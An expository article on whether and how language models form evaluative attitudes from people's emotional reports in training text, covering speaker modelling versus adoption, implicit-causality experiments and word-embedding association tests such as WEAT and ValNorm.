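# How language models learn to judge things good or bad from the way people report feelings

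## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on them. People wrote most of that text, and in much of it they say how they feel about things, such as that they love a song, hate Mondays or dread the dentist. An *emotional report* is a sentence that says what someone feels about something. People also state such feelings as facts about the thing itself, as when someone who hates a song calls it terrible. A model that learns from both kinds of sentence might form its own judgment of the song. Researchers have only partly worked out whether this happens, and how.

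### From a feeling to a property of the dog

Here are three sentences that someone might write after a bad walk in the park:

- I was terrified of the dog.
- The dog was terrifying.
- Dogs like that are dangerous.

"I was terrified of the dog" describes the writer, who is the *experiencer*, the one who has the feeling. The dog is the *stimulus*, the thing the feeling is about. The sentence could be true even if the dog was small and friendly, and a reader who likes dogs has no reason to dispute it.

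"The dog was terrifying" doesn't mention the writer. The dog presumably terrified somebody, but because the sentence doesn't name them, the terror looks like a property of the dog, like its colour or weight. A reader who found the same dog sweet can therefore disagree. English has whole classes of verbs and adjectives that make it easy to describe feelings this way.

"Dogs like that are dangerous" also leaves out the feeling. It makes a claim about the harm a kind of dog does, rather than about one encounter, and someone could check it against records of dog bites. Fear is some evidence of danger, so the inference has some basis. But a reader who sees only this sentence can't tell whether it rests on a hundred attacks or on one nervous walker.

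### How a model learns from text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution over the next token given the tokens before it, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). A token is a word or a piece of one. Given "I was terrified of the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with a fair amount going to "dark", some to "dog" and almost none to "of".

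During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token was "dog" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.2 it would be about 1.6. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. This pushes the model towards what people write, without checking whether, for example, dogs are dangerous.

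Predicting what people write requires some ability to recognize how they feel. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. A model that can tell the two customers apart therefore predicts both messages better.

Developers call this first, long phase *pretraining* and its product a *base model*. A base model continues any text, in any voice. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant and adjusting the parameters so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and harmless. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Most of the training experiments on values use it because it takes far less computation than pretraining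 a large model again.

### Embeddings, hidden states, directions and valence

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Training adjusts these lists until tokens with similar uses have similar lists, so "dog" ends up close to "puppy" and far from "invoice". A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors a and b. It equals a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes this kind of similarity and the probability that two words occur together as ways to measure the associations a model has learned.

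The word "dog" enters the model with the same embedding in every sentence. A series of layers then updates the vector at each word, using the words before it. The vector at a given word and layer is a *hidden state*. Because the model reads from left to right, the hidden state at "dog" can reflect the terror in "I was terrified of the dog" but not in "The dog was terrifying", where the adjective comes after "dog".

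Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and researchers often find that a property such as sentiment varies along a single *direction* in that space. To estimate such directions, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collect replies in which a model expresses some value, such as benevolence, and replies in which it does not. They average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other. The same method would work with favourable and unfavourable sentences about dogs as the two groups. Researchers can then measure how far any new hidden state lies along the direction. They can also add the direction to the hidden states while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes, which they call *steering*.

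Steering can also show whether pretraining still matters in a finished assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early, half-trained versions of a model and found that they could still steer the model after post-training. Post-training seems to strengthen or weaken such traits more than it creates them, so what people wrote about dogs in the pretraining text could plausibly affect the finished assistant.

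*Valence* is how positive or negative a word, a feeling or an internal state is. Anthropic describes positive-valence emotions as those associated with pleasure. Terror has negative valence and delight has positive valence. But the valence of a feeling doesn't determine whether someone judges its cause to be good or bad. A horror fan who calls a film terrifying is recommending it. A model could therefore represent "terrifying" as unpleasant without representing whether the thing it describes is good or bad.

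### What counts as an attitude

An *evaluative attitude* is a model's stable tendency to treat something as good or bad in what it says or chooses. This definition is functional, so it describes what the model does and leaves open whether the model feels anything. The philosopher Chalmers is similarly cautious in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes chat models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

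A definition like this is only useful if an attitude predicts something. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a test of this for factual belief. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, for instance whether a patient has kidney disease, what bet to take on it and whether to order a test. They then inferred a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The same standard for attitudes would require one number for how well a model regards dogs to help predict many different answers and choices about dogs, so a single rude remark about a dog wouldn't be enough to show an attitude.

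In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. They varied the task around the choice, such as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task moved the models' preferences far more than rewording the question did. The broad order of what the models valued stayed stable, but the rates at which they traded one outcome against another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. "This model dislikes dogs" is therefore a claim about some range of settings. It also needs more than one kind of test, because what models say they prefer often differs from what they pick, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

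### Three things a model could learn

Suppose the training text contains many thousands of reports from people whom dogs have frightened.

At minimum, a model could learn an *association*. If "dog" often appears near "terrified", "bit" and "screamed", the word takes on a negative tone, even if no one in particular holds a negative view of dogs. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models built purely from word statistics reproduced human results on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts with good or bad words. A model can have such associations and still give even-handed answers. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found stereotyped word associations and biased decisions in models that showed no bias on the usual direct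 tests.

A model could instead learn about the people who write. On the *speaker modelling* account, the model learns from "I was terrified of the dog" that some speakers fear dogs, and what those speakers tend to say next. Andreas demonstrated the idea on a small scale. He trained a small network on 10,000 artificial documents, each by an author who believed one set of propositions (A), a different set (B), or everything in both. The documents weren't labelled by author, but a simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's hidden state partway through a document. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state of A-type documents, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network could write as either type of author, though as a whole it believed neither A nor B. Similarly, a model could write fluently as people who fear dogs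 and as people who breed them without having any attitude to dogs itself.

The remaining possibility is *adoption*, in which the model's own default judgment of dogs shifts. A chat model's default judgment is the one it gives when nobody has told it to be someone else. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, adoption might be a special case of speaker modelling, in which the model now treats the Assistant as one of the people who are wary of dogs. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the related worry that the Assistant inherits its values from fragments of many speakers, including values its developers never intended.

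The most direct evidence for adoption comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which a human character gives good advice about spreadsheets while their body language, such as fingers pausing over the keyboard, suggests that they dislike the work. The character never complains, and the researchers removed stories whose narration stated the preference outright. When later offered a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, the model chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the character seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. Models trained on the stories of enjoyment also showed a stronger preference for logic puzzles, which no story mentioned.

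These stories differ greatly from ordinary text. All the stories in a set implied consistent attitudes, and each set paired a dislike of one task with a liking for the other, whereas the internet includes both frightened walkers and devoted owners. Still, the experiment shows that a model can adopt a character's attitude even when no one in the text states it.

### Telling them apart

The three accounts predict different behavior when someone asks a model directly about dogs, gives it another role, or gives it a task that requires a choice.

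| | Direct question | Another role | A task with a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Little change in a considered answer; negative tone in word-pairing tests | Much the same tone in every role | Perhaps a slight tilt against dogs |
| Speaker modelling | Default answer unchanged; the model can say who fears dogs and why | Answer follows the role: wary as a bitten postman, fond as a breeder | Choice follows the role; default choice unchanged |
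| Adoption | Default answer more negative | Part of the shift may remain, even in roles with no reason to fear dogs | Fewer options with dogs, even when nobody asked for an opinion |

A direct question is the easiest test to run and probably the least informative, since developers train assistants to give balanced answers to questions of opinion. Choices are harder to keep neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break a user's tie between two leisure activities by picking one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. If dog-walking were one of the activities, a model that had adopted a dislike of it should pick it less often. But a lopsided choice alone can't establish that the model adopted the dislike, because biased decisions also turned up in the models that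 had biased word associations but gave unbiased direct answers.

The role test needs the most careful interpretation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found that a belief they had trained into a model remained when they gave the model another role. *Story Imprinting* found that, after training on helpful characters with one odd habit and dismissive characters with another, the Assistant mostly showed the helpful characters' habit but switched to the other when told to be dismissive. The results may differ because the *Story Imprinting* data included characters who fit the new role and had a different habit. A dislike of dogs that survives a change of role is therefore good evidence against pure speaker modelling, but one that disappears could still be a real attitude that only the Assistant holds.

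The two are not cleanly separated inside the model either. Han and colleagues found that the directions behind values a model expresses by default partly overlap with the directions behind values it expresses on instruction.

### The kinds of evidence

No single study follows the whole path from "I was terrified of the dog" in the training text to an assistant that steers its user away from dogs. Each kind of evidence covers a stretch of it:

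- Linguistic analysis can establish which sentences turn a feeling into a property of its object, and behavioural tests can establish whether models draw the same inference.
- Embedding association studies measure the tone that a word has picked up from its neighbours. They bear on association and can't separate speaker modelling from adoption.
- Probes are simple classifiers or regressions that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. They can show that a model holds information about sentiment or preference, though not that it uses it.
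- Interventions test for use. Researchers steer the model, or copy part of its internal activity from one input into another (*activation patching*), and watch whether the output changes. Probes and interventions together can also test whether "I can't stand that dog" and "it is wrong to keep that dog" rely on the same machinery.
- Training experiments change the text and measure the model afterwards, so they alone can tie an attitude to the sentences that caused it.
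- Studies of *content curation*, the choice or removal of training text by its topic or by what it explicitly says, test whether deleting "dogs like that are dangerous" achieves much while "I was terrified of the dog" stays in.

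## What grammar does with a feeling, and whether models follow it

A model that treats "I was terrified of the dog" and "The dog was terrifying" as unrelated can learn a lot about frightened people from the first sentence but nothing about dogs. Connecting the two at least gives the model a way to get from people's feelings to a judgment of what those feelings are about.

### Verbs and adjectives of feeling

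English verbs of emotion fall into two main groups. With "fear", "love", "hate" and "admire", the experiencer is the subject, as in "I fear the dog". With "frighten", "delight", "annoy" and "disgust", the stimulus is the subject and the experiencer is the object, as in "The dog frightens me". The two sentences describe much the same state. But the subject of a sentence is often whoever is doing something, so the second sentence makes the dog sound responsible, even if it did nothing.

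The "frighten" group also gives us adjectives such as "frightening", "annoying" and "disgusting", which let a writer leave out who has the feeling. In the "fear" group, the "-ing" form describes whoever has the feeling (a loving dog is one that loves), so writers describe the object of the feeling with words like "lovable", "detestable" and "admirable". These words can add a claim that the verb didn't contain. "Admirable" doesn't just mean that someone can be admired, the way "washable" means that a coat can be washed. It means that they deserve admiration, even if nobody has noticed them yet.

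"Damn" works differently again. The linguist Christopher Potts (2007) calls such words *expressives* and separates their meaning from the facts a sentence states. In "The damn dog isn't in the garden", the negation applies only to where the dog is, so the speaker is still annoyed. "The damn dog ran off last year" expresses annoyance now, even though the verb is in the past tense. A listener who replies "That's not true" is disputing the claim about the dog, not the annoyance. An expressive is therefore good evidence of how the speaker feels, but it adds no checkable claim about the dog.

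### Whose taste?

"Tasty" and "fun" have prompted a longer dispute. Linguists call them *predicates of personal taste*, and disagree about whether they contain a hidden judge.

Suppose Gary says "The soup is tasty" and Anna replies "No, it isn't". If Gary's sentence were short for "The soup is tasty to me", Anna would have no reason to deny it, since the soup could be tasty to him and not to her. Yet they seem to disagree, and neither seems to have made a mistake. Peter Lasersohn (2005) therefore proposed that the sentence's truth depends on a judge who is not part of its content. On this view, "The soup is tasty" is true relative to a world w, a time t and a judge j if the soup tastes good to j in w at t. Gary accepts and Anna rejects the same content, each as their own judge.

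Tamina Stephenson (2007) also uses a judge, but she keeps a slot for a taster in the grammar of "tasty", filled by an unpronounced element. That element usually refers to the judge but can refer to someone else, which explains how a person watching a cat empty its bowl can call the new cat food tasty without wanting any. "I find it tasty" makes clear that the speaker is the taster.

A language model can't taste soup, so it can't be the judge in the way that Gary and Anna are. To predict what follows "The soup is tasty", it needs another judge, which could be the writer, people in general or the Assistant. Speaker modelling requires only the writer as judge, while adoption would mean that the Assistant has started to make such judgements too.

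Some evaluative words depend on a judge less than "tasty" does. In *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)*, Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche and colleagues (2026) rank kinds of language from most to least subjective. Taste predicates such as "a joy to read" come first. Aesthetic words such as "elegant" come next, because they depend on shared norms as well as individual preference. Then come statements of what someone should do, followed by words such as "successfully", which describe a thing relative to a standard of quality. Statements about what is likely come last, because evidence can in principle settle them.

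### When a feeling becomes a standard

In their *appraisal framework* (2005), the linguists James Martin and Peter White divide evaluative language into *affect*, which expresses feelings, *judgement*, which evaluates people's conduct and character, and *appreciation*, which evaluates things. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) repeats the sentence frames that Martin and White suggest for recognizing each. "I feel happy about it" fits the frame for affect, "It was kind of her to do that" fits the one for judgement, and "I consider it beautiful" fits the one for appreciation.

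Martin and White treat affect as basic. In their account, feelings become judgement when a community turns them into shared standards for how people should behave, and appreciation when it turns them into shared standards for what things are worth. If they are right, a model that learns from emotional reports is learning from the kind of feelings that value judgments develop from.

One way to test the claim is to see whether a speaker can call something good or bad and then deny the feeling that should go with it, or report the feeling and then deny the judgment.

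| Sentence | Added remark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I fear that dog | but it doesn't frighten me | Contradiction |
| That dog is frightening | but it doesn't frighten me | Fine, if it frightens others |
| The soup is tasty | but I don't like the taste | Odd, unless the speaker means someone else's taste |
| That damn dog is asleep | and I have nothing against it | Odd |
| I love that film | but it is bad | Fine |

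The last row is a problem for any simple version of the claim. If "it is bad" only reported the speaker's dislike, "I love it, but it is bad" would be a contradiction, yet people often say it about films, songs and cigarettes. Martin and White answer that the standard belongs to the community. The speaker loves the film but knows that it fails by the standards film-goers share.

That answer works less well for someone who says "I love bacon, and so does everyone I know, but eating it is wrong". The verdict matches neither the speaker's feeling about bacon nor the community's. It may come from a different feeling, such as pity for pigs, but then a reader who knows only how people feel about bacon can't work out what they think of eating it.

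In a language model's training text, people's feelings about a thing usually agree with their verdicts on it, so linking the two improves prediction. But a model that always treated "I love it" as meaning "it is good" would predict poorly when the next words were "but it is bad". Training therefore favors learning both the link and its exceptions.

### What comes after "because"

Psychologists test how people get from a feeling to its object by asking them to finish sentences, and the same test is easy to give to models. Most people who finish "Gary feared Anna because" say something about Anna, for instance that she was violent. After "Gary scared Anna because", they tend to say something about Gary. This tendency is called *implicit causality*, because the verb suggests where the cause lies before anyone has stated one. Anna is the object of "feared" and Gary is the subject of "scared",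 but in both cases people look for the reason in the stimulus, which is whatever the feeling is about.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early result on chat models. Cai and colleagues gave 32 such sentences, 1,000 times each, to ChatGPT, in versions from January and February 2023, and to Vicuna, a smaller open model. The two people in each sentence differed in gender, so the next pronoun showed whom the explanation was about. ChatGPT's pronoun referred to the object in 95% of cases after verbs like "fear" and 0% after verbs like "scare", and Vicuna's did in 89% and 1%. Because the models' training data might have included accounts of the original human experiments, Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis without the example sentences that had appeared in print, and the pattern held.

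Both models therefore tracked whom an emotional report presents as the cause of the emotion. The completions also go beyond Gary's feeling, since "Gary feared Anna because she was violent" presents her violence as a fact, which "Gary thought she was violent" would not.

But this doesn't show that the models shared Gary's judgment, because the result fits speaker modelling as well as adoption. The prompt ended in "because", so the models had to give a reason, and a reason for fear is normally something bad. A novelist who had never met an Anna would finish the sentence the same way. Anna is also just a name the experimenters picked, and the test doesn't measure whether the models think worse of Annas afterwards.

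### Mixed results from other models

Other studies of implicit causality have found weaker or patchier effects. Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, tested six models from 2018 to 2020. They compared them with human scores for 305 verbs, based on sentences that 96 people had completed. If s completions refer to the subject and o to the object, a verb's score is

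bias = 100 × (s − o) / (s + o),

which runs from −100, where everyone blames the object, to 100, where everyone blames the subject. The list includes verbs such as "praise" and "apologise", which describe actions more than feelings.

Once the researchers corrected for the models' general preferences for certain pronouns and positions, the four models that read the text on both sides of a gap had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.73 with the human scores. The two GPT models, which predict the next word from left to right as chat models do, reached only 0.23 and 0.38. A simple regression on the GPT models' internal representations of the verbs predicted the human scores considerably better, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.49, so the models seem to have held more information about where causes lie than they used.

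A second experiment used sentences in which the stated cause goes against the verb. In "John criticised Mary because he was fed up", the verb suggests that Mary is the cause, but the explanation is about John. The models with the strongest verb bias made more mistakes on these sentences. A model that made a similar error with emotional reports would judge their objects unfairly. Someone who writes "I hated the hotel because I had just lost my job" has given no reason to avoid the hotel. Newer models are far better at working out what a pronoun refers to, so they probably wouldn't misread a cause that plain. But most reports of hating a hotel don't mention the writer's job, so the text contains nothing to counter the verb's suggestion that the hotel was at fault.

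Choosing the right pronoun is also easier than giving a sensible reason. Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, found that GPT-2 generally preferred the pronoun that fitted the verb, except when the verb pointed to a female subject, where it did no better than chance. They had people rate 1,000 of its explanations for reasonableness from 1 to 5, and only 32% averaged 4 or more. One low-rated explanation was that the woman surprised the man because *he* was wearing a black suit and tie. For more frequent verbs, GPT-2's pronouns matched human preferences better, but its explanations were no more reasonable. GPT-2 seems to have learned the pronoun pattern from word statistics without learning much about why people surprise each other.

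More recent models haven't closed the gap. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, tested GPT-4o, two Llama models and a Qwen model on 271 verbs, asking in four ways. In the closest match to people, Llama 3.3 70B chose the subject 19.4 percentage points more often after subject-biased verbs such as "infuriate" than after object-biased verbs such as "praise", compared with a difference of 47.2 points for people. GPT-4o showed the effect properly only when asked a yes-or-no question, and Qwen only when the next sentence already began with a pronoun.

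GPT-4o is probably no worse at this than the ChatGPT of early 2023, and differences between the tests could explain much of the contrast. Cai's prompts ended in "because", while Lam's first sentence ended in a full stop, as in "John infuriated Bill." After a full stop, people mostly go on to explain what happened, but models may not. *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs as a tool for benchmarking* (2025) found that none of the German models it tested had this preference for explanations, and that only the largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, came closer to people's choices of whom to mention next. If a model describes what Bill did next, its continuation is still compatible with John having caused his fury, because it doesn't address the cause.

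Post-training may narrow this difference. Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues report in *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models* that training models to follow instructions strengthened such preferences about how a text continues, by an amount that depended on the model's size. The newest models in Lam's test date from 2024, so it is unclear how strong implicit causality is in the best models of 2026.

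### Good and bad days without a feeling word

Many texts reveal a feeling without naming it. People who blog about their day are more likely to write "I got a parking ticket" than "I am unhappy", and readers infer the feeling. Reed, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Lexico-Functional Patterns for First-Person Affect*, tried to extract the patterns that make this inference possible.

They started from earlier work by Pranav Anand and Kevin Reschke, who treated a verb as a function that takes the writer's attitude to each participant and returns an attitude to the event. If a liked participant counts as +1 and a disliked one as −1, the rule for possession amounts to multiplication:

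attitude(X has Y) = attitude(X) × attitude(Y).

A rival winning a prize is bad news (−1 × +1 = −1), and a rival getting a reprimand is good news (−1 × −1 = +1). Reed's team pointed out that the rule is much simpler in the first person. People generally like themselves, so X is +1 and the event is as good or bad as Y. Readers can also apply the rule backwards. If they can tell that someone is pleased to have Y, they can infer that Y is good, even without the word "good" or any word for a feeling.

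The researchers labelled 917 blog stories as positive or negative by hand, used them to label several thousand more automatically, and had a program look for word patterns typical of each kind. On test sentences that people had rated consistently, the best existing sentiment classifier scored 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The new patterns scored only 0.53 on their own, but 0.75 when combined with two other classifiers.

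The positive patterns mostly described events, such as swimming, dancing or having dinner. The negative ones tended to describe private states with the writer as experiencer, such as not knowing what to do, needing money or not trusting someone. If other text is similar, explicit reports of private states may give a gloomier picture of life than descriptions of events do.

The list of negative patterns also shows how this kind of learning can go wrong, because it includes having an X-ray. Each sentence in the training set inherited the label of its whole story, and stories that mention X-rays are often about bad experiences. But an X-ray is a good thing to have if your arm might be broken. A model that learned from the same stories could easily pick up the negative association, in the previous section's sense of the word, and would need other text to learn that X-rays help.

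Hannah Rashkin and colleagues (2016) built a related resource called *connotation frames*, which Reed and colleagues describe as representations of the feelings that particular verbs typically convey. A frame records, among other things, how the writer probably regards the verb's subject and object and how the event affects each of them. For example, someone who writes that a company "violated" a rule usually disapproves of the company and thinks the rule is worth keeping. Verbs like this convey a judgment without any adjective, so removing sentences that explicitly call things good or bad would still leave these verbs in the training text.

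### Telling feelings from verdicts

Even if models learned to turn feelings into judgments, they may not be able to tell the two apart. Imamovic's team tested this with Martin and White's categories. A trained linguist and three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, labelled the same 440 sentences from TED talks. The models found 84 to 90% of the sentences the linguist marked as affect, but only 38 to 54% of those marked as appreciation and 16 to 22% of those marked as judgement. They mislabelled many of the appreciation and judgement sentences as affect.

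The models mistook verdicts on people and things for expressions of feeling, whereas this topic might lead one to expect the opposite mistake. But the categories are hard for people as well. Student linguists agreed with each other least on judgement, and Imamovic and colleagues found that the models matched the trained linguist better than the students did. Some of the sentences are also ambiguous. For a remark about people who "just didn't really like the music", one student chose affect, since the people had a feeling, and another chose judgement, since the speaker seemed to be assessing them. Low scores on this task may partly reflect the lack of a clear boundary between the categories in the language itself.

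How well models label feelings doesn't show how often they express them. Freijedo Aduna's team sorted the sentences of human and AI-written peer reviews of research papers by function. Sentences that express the reviewer's state of mind, such as "I am happy with the responses", made up 2.3% of the human reviews and 0.2% of the AI ones. (These are whole sentences, so they aren't expressives in Potts's sense.) Plain assertions made up 73.5% of the human reviews and 84.6% of the AI ones. A model that calls a method weak without saying that it was disappointed gives the verdict but omits the experiencer. Developers train assistants to write in this detached way, so the figures don't show whether the model made a feeling-like judgment. They do mean that AI-written text, which may end up in later training data, could contain fewer emotional reports than human text of the same kind.

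### First person and third person

In psychology, "appraisal" has a slightly different meaning than in Martin and White's framework. It refers to how a person judges a situation, including how pleasant it is, how much effort it takes, whether it is fair and who is responsible. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), in a version from October 2026, compares the appraisals of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with those of 72 people in the United States. The study uses 270 short scenarios, each designed to evoke one of 15 emotions. In a typical prompt, the reader has to imagine a situation in which they felt, say, guilt, and then rate it on one of 17 scales.

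The models' appraisals broadly resembled human ones but were much more uniform. A simple classifier that identified a scenario's emotion from the ratings scored 0.63 to 0.80 on the models' ratings and 0.26 on people's. The models also agreed with each other more than groups of people did. The gap was largest for disgust, where agreement on how the 17 scales ranked was 0.846 among models and 0.378 among people (1 is perfect agreement). In the open model Olmo 3, the low variation within each emotion was already there in pretraining. When models learn from many people's reports of disgust, they apparently lose much of the disagreement among them.

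When the researchers left out the emotion word, the models often described a different feeling from the intended one. No model described contempt in any scenario written to evoke it, and frustration was the most common substitute for other emotions. This resembles the TED talk result, since contempt involves a low opinion of a person, while frustration requires only an obstacle. But the people in the study always saw the emotion word, so there is no human score for comparison, and the scenarios may not have suggested contempt strongly enough.

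The study also changed "Imagine you are a person who" to "Consider a person who". In the third person, some models rated bad situations as less effortful, less unpleasant and less unfair. All 21 significant changes on the two effort scales were toward less effort. For contempt, the effect in DeepSeek R1 was 0.77, on a measure where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every first-person rating was higher than every third-person one. This is roughly what we would expect from the grammar, because an event seems worse to someone in the experiencer's place.

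However, most of the effect came from a few models. Out of 255 combinations of emotion and scale, Muse Glimmer 30B changed significantly on 38, DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4 on 10 each, and Gemini 3.7 Flash on one. GPT-5.6 Luna and three others changed on none. The framing also affected only how models answered a prompt. In an experiment on training text, described in a later section, first-person wording made no detectable difference.

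## Embedding association studies

A word can pick up a good or bad tone from the words near it, even without grammatical cues. Embedding association studies measure this tone. They show that researchers can recover likes and dislikes from text alone, but they provide little evidence about whether a model judges anything.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

In the Implicit Association Test, people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than with unpleasant ones, and the reverse is true for insects. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced the reaction times with cosines between word vectors. *Science* published a revised version in 2017, and the method became known as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

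It starts with a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones. The score of a word w is its mean cosine with the words in A minus its mean cosine with the words in B:

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b).

A positive score means that w is closer to the pleasant words. To compare two sets of target words, X and Y, the test computes an effect size:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

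Here is an example with made-up numbers, where X contains two flowers and Y two insects.

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.16, so d is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. The test then regroups the words in every possible way to see whether chance could produce such a difference. There are six ways to split four words into two labelled pairs, and only the true grouping gives 0.30. A probability of one in six is too high to rule out chance, so a real test needs more words.

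Caliskan-Islam's team used the names of 25 flowers and 25 insects, 25 pleasant words such as "caress" and "rainbow", and 25 unpleasant words such as "filth" and "vomit", all taken from the original psychology experiment. Their word vectors came from GloVe, a widely used embedding method, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The vectors associated flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, with an effect size of 1.50 and a probability below one in ten million of getting that result by chance. The 32 people in the original experiment had shown an effect of 1.35. For musical instruments and weapons, the effect sizes were 1.53 for the vectors and 1.66 for people. The human and vector figures aren't comparable, because the first depend on how much people vary and the second on how much words vary.

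The effect size also shows only that the flowers are closer to pleasant words than the insects are, not that the insects are unpleasant. Adding 0.5 to every score in the table would put the wasp firmly on the pleasant side but leave d at 1.9.

### What the counts leave out

GloVe starts from a large table of counts. As the German social science institute GESIS explains in its guide to the method, a window size determines how close two words must be to count as occurring together. If Xᵢⱼ is the count for words i and j, with nearer neighbours usually counting for more, GloVe looks for vectors w and constants b such that

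wᵢ · wⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ.

Counts of which words appear together cannot be used to distinguish "I hate X" from "X is hateful". "I hate dogs" adds to the count for "dogs" and "hate", while "Dogs are hateful" adds to the count for "dogs" and "hateful". These counts go into different cells of the table, but "hate" and "hateful" appear near similar words and so have similar vectors. Both sentences therefore move the vector for "dogs" towards those of the unpleasant words. A low score for "dogs" could come from many people being frightened of dogs, many people judging dogs to be bad, or any mixture of the two.

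The method also doesn't identify who has the feeling. "Dogs hate fireworks" puts "hate" near "dogs" just as "I hate dogs" does, although in the first sentence the dogs are the ones doing the hating. It ignores negation too, so "Dogs aren't dangerous" still counts as placing "dangerous" near "dogs". In a large enough collection of text such cases may matter little, because most things that appear near unpleasant words are unpleasant. But the method links feelings to their objects without distinguishing the two, so it needs none of the inferences described in the previous section.

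### Scoring single words

Comparing flowers with insects is a coarse test of valence. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, instead scored words one at a time. Their method, ValNorm, divides s(w), defined above, by the standard deviation of w's cosines with all 50 pleasant and unpleasant words, then correlates these scores with human ratings of pleasantness.

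Seven sets of English embeddings reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 with ratings that American college students gave 399 words in the 1980s. The sets came from four algorithms and from text as different as news, tweets and film subtitles, so the result doesn't depend on one source. One set, whose makers had reduced its social biases, still scored 0.86.

The figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because most of the 399 words are very pleasant or very unpleasant. "Loyalty" and "torture" are easier to put in the right order than "carpet" and "ladder". The correlations were lower for longer lists of 1,034 and 13,915 words, which contain more mild words.

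Toney-Wails and Caliskan then translated the pleasant and unpleasant words and repeated the test in six more languages. The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.73 in Turkish to 0.87 in English. With English text from each decade between 1800 and 1990, they stayed between 0.75 and 0.82, even though the ratings were modern. Gender stereotypes were much less stable across the seven languages. The effect size for associating men with science and women with the arts had a variance of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for flowers and insects, partly because of grammar. In Polish, the stereotype appeared reversed because most of the science words were feminine nouns. Removing the direction for grammatical gender from the embeddings moved the result back towards the usual stereotype.

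More recent work on different data found similar results for valence. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared the directions along which valence varies in English, Polish and French embeddings and found them highly similar, especially in English and Polish. The differences between French and the other two involved many plant names, technical terms and proper names, which are probably noise.

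If valence is this stable, the pleasantness of kindness and the unpleasantness of vomit are among the easiest evaluations to learn from text, because nearly everyone agrees on them and few reports conflict. Dogs are a harder case because some people fear them and others like them, and a single score for "dog" averages over both groups.

### Words inside sentences

ValNorm works on static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. *VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) adapted the test to contextual embeddings, which are a language model's hidden states. It mainly used GPT-2, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

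The researchers placed each word in four kinds of sentence. One added almost no meaning ("This is" followed by the word), and one was a random sentence from Reddit. The other two used templates such as "It is very unpleasant to think of", followed by the word. In the *aligned* version, the template matched how people had rated the word, so "murder" got the unpleasant template. In the *misaligned* version, "murder" got the pleasant one.

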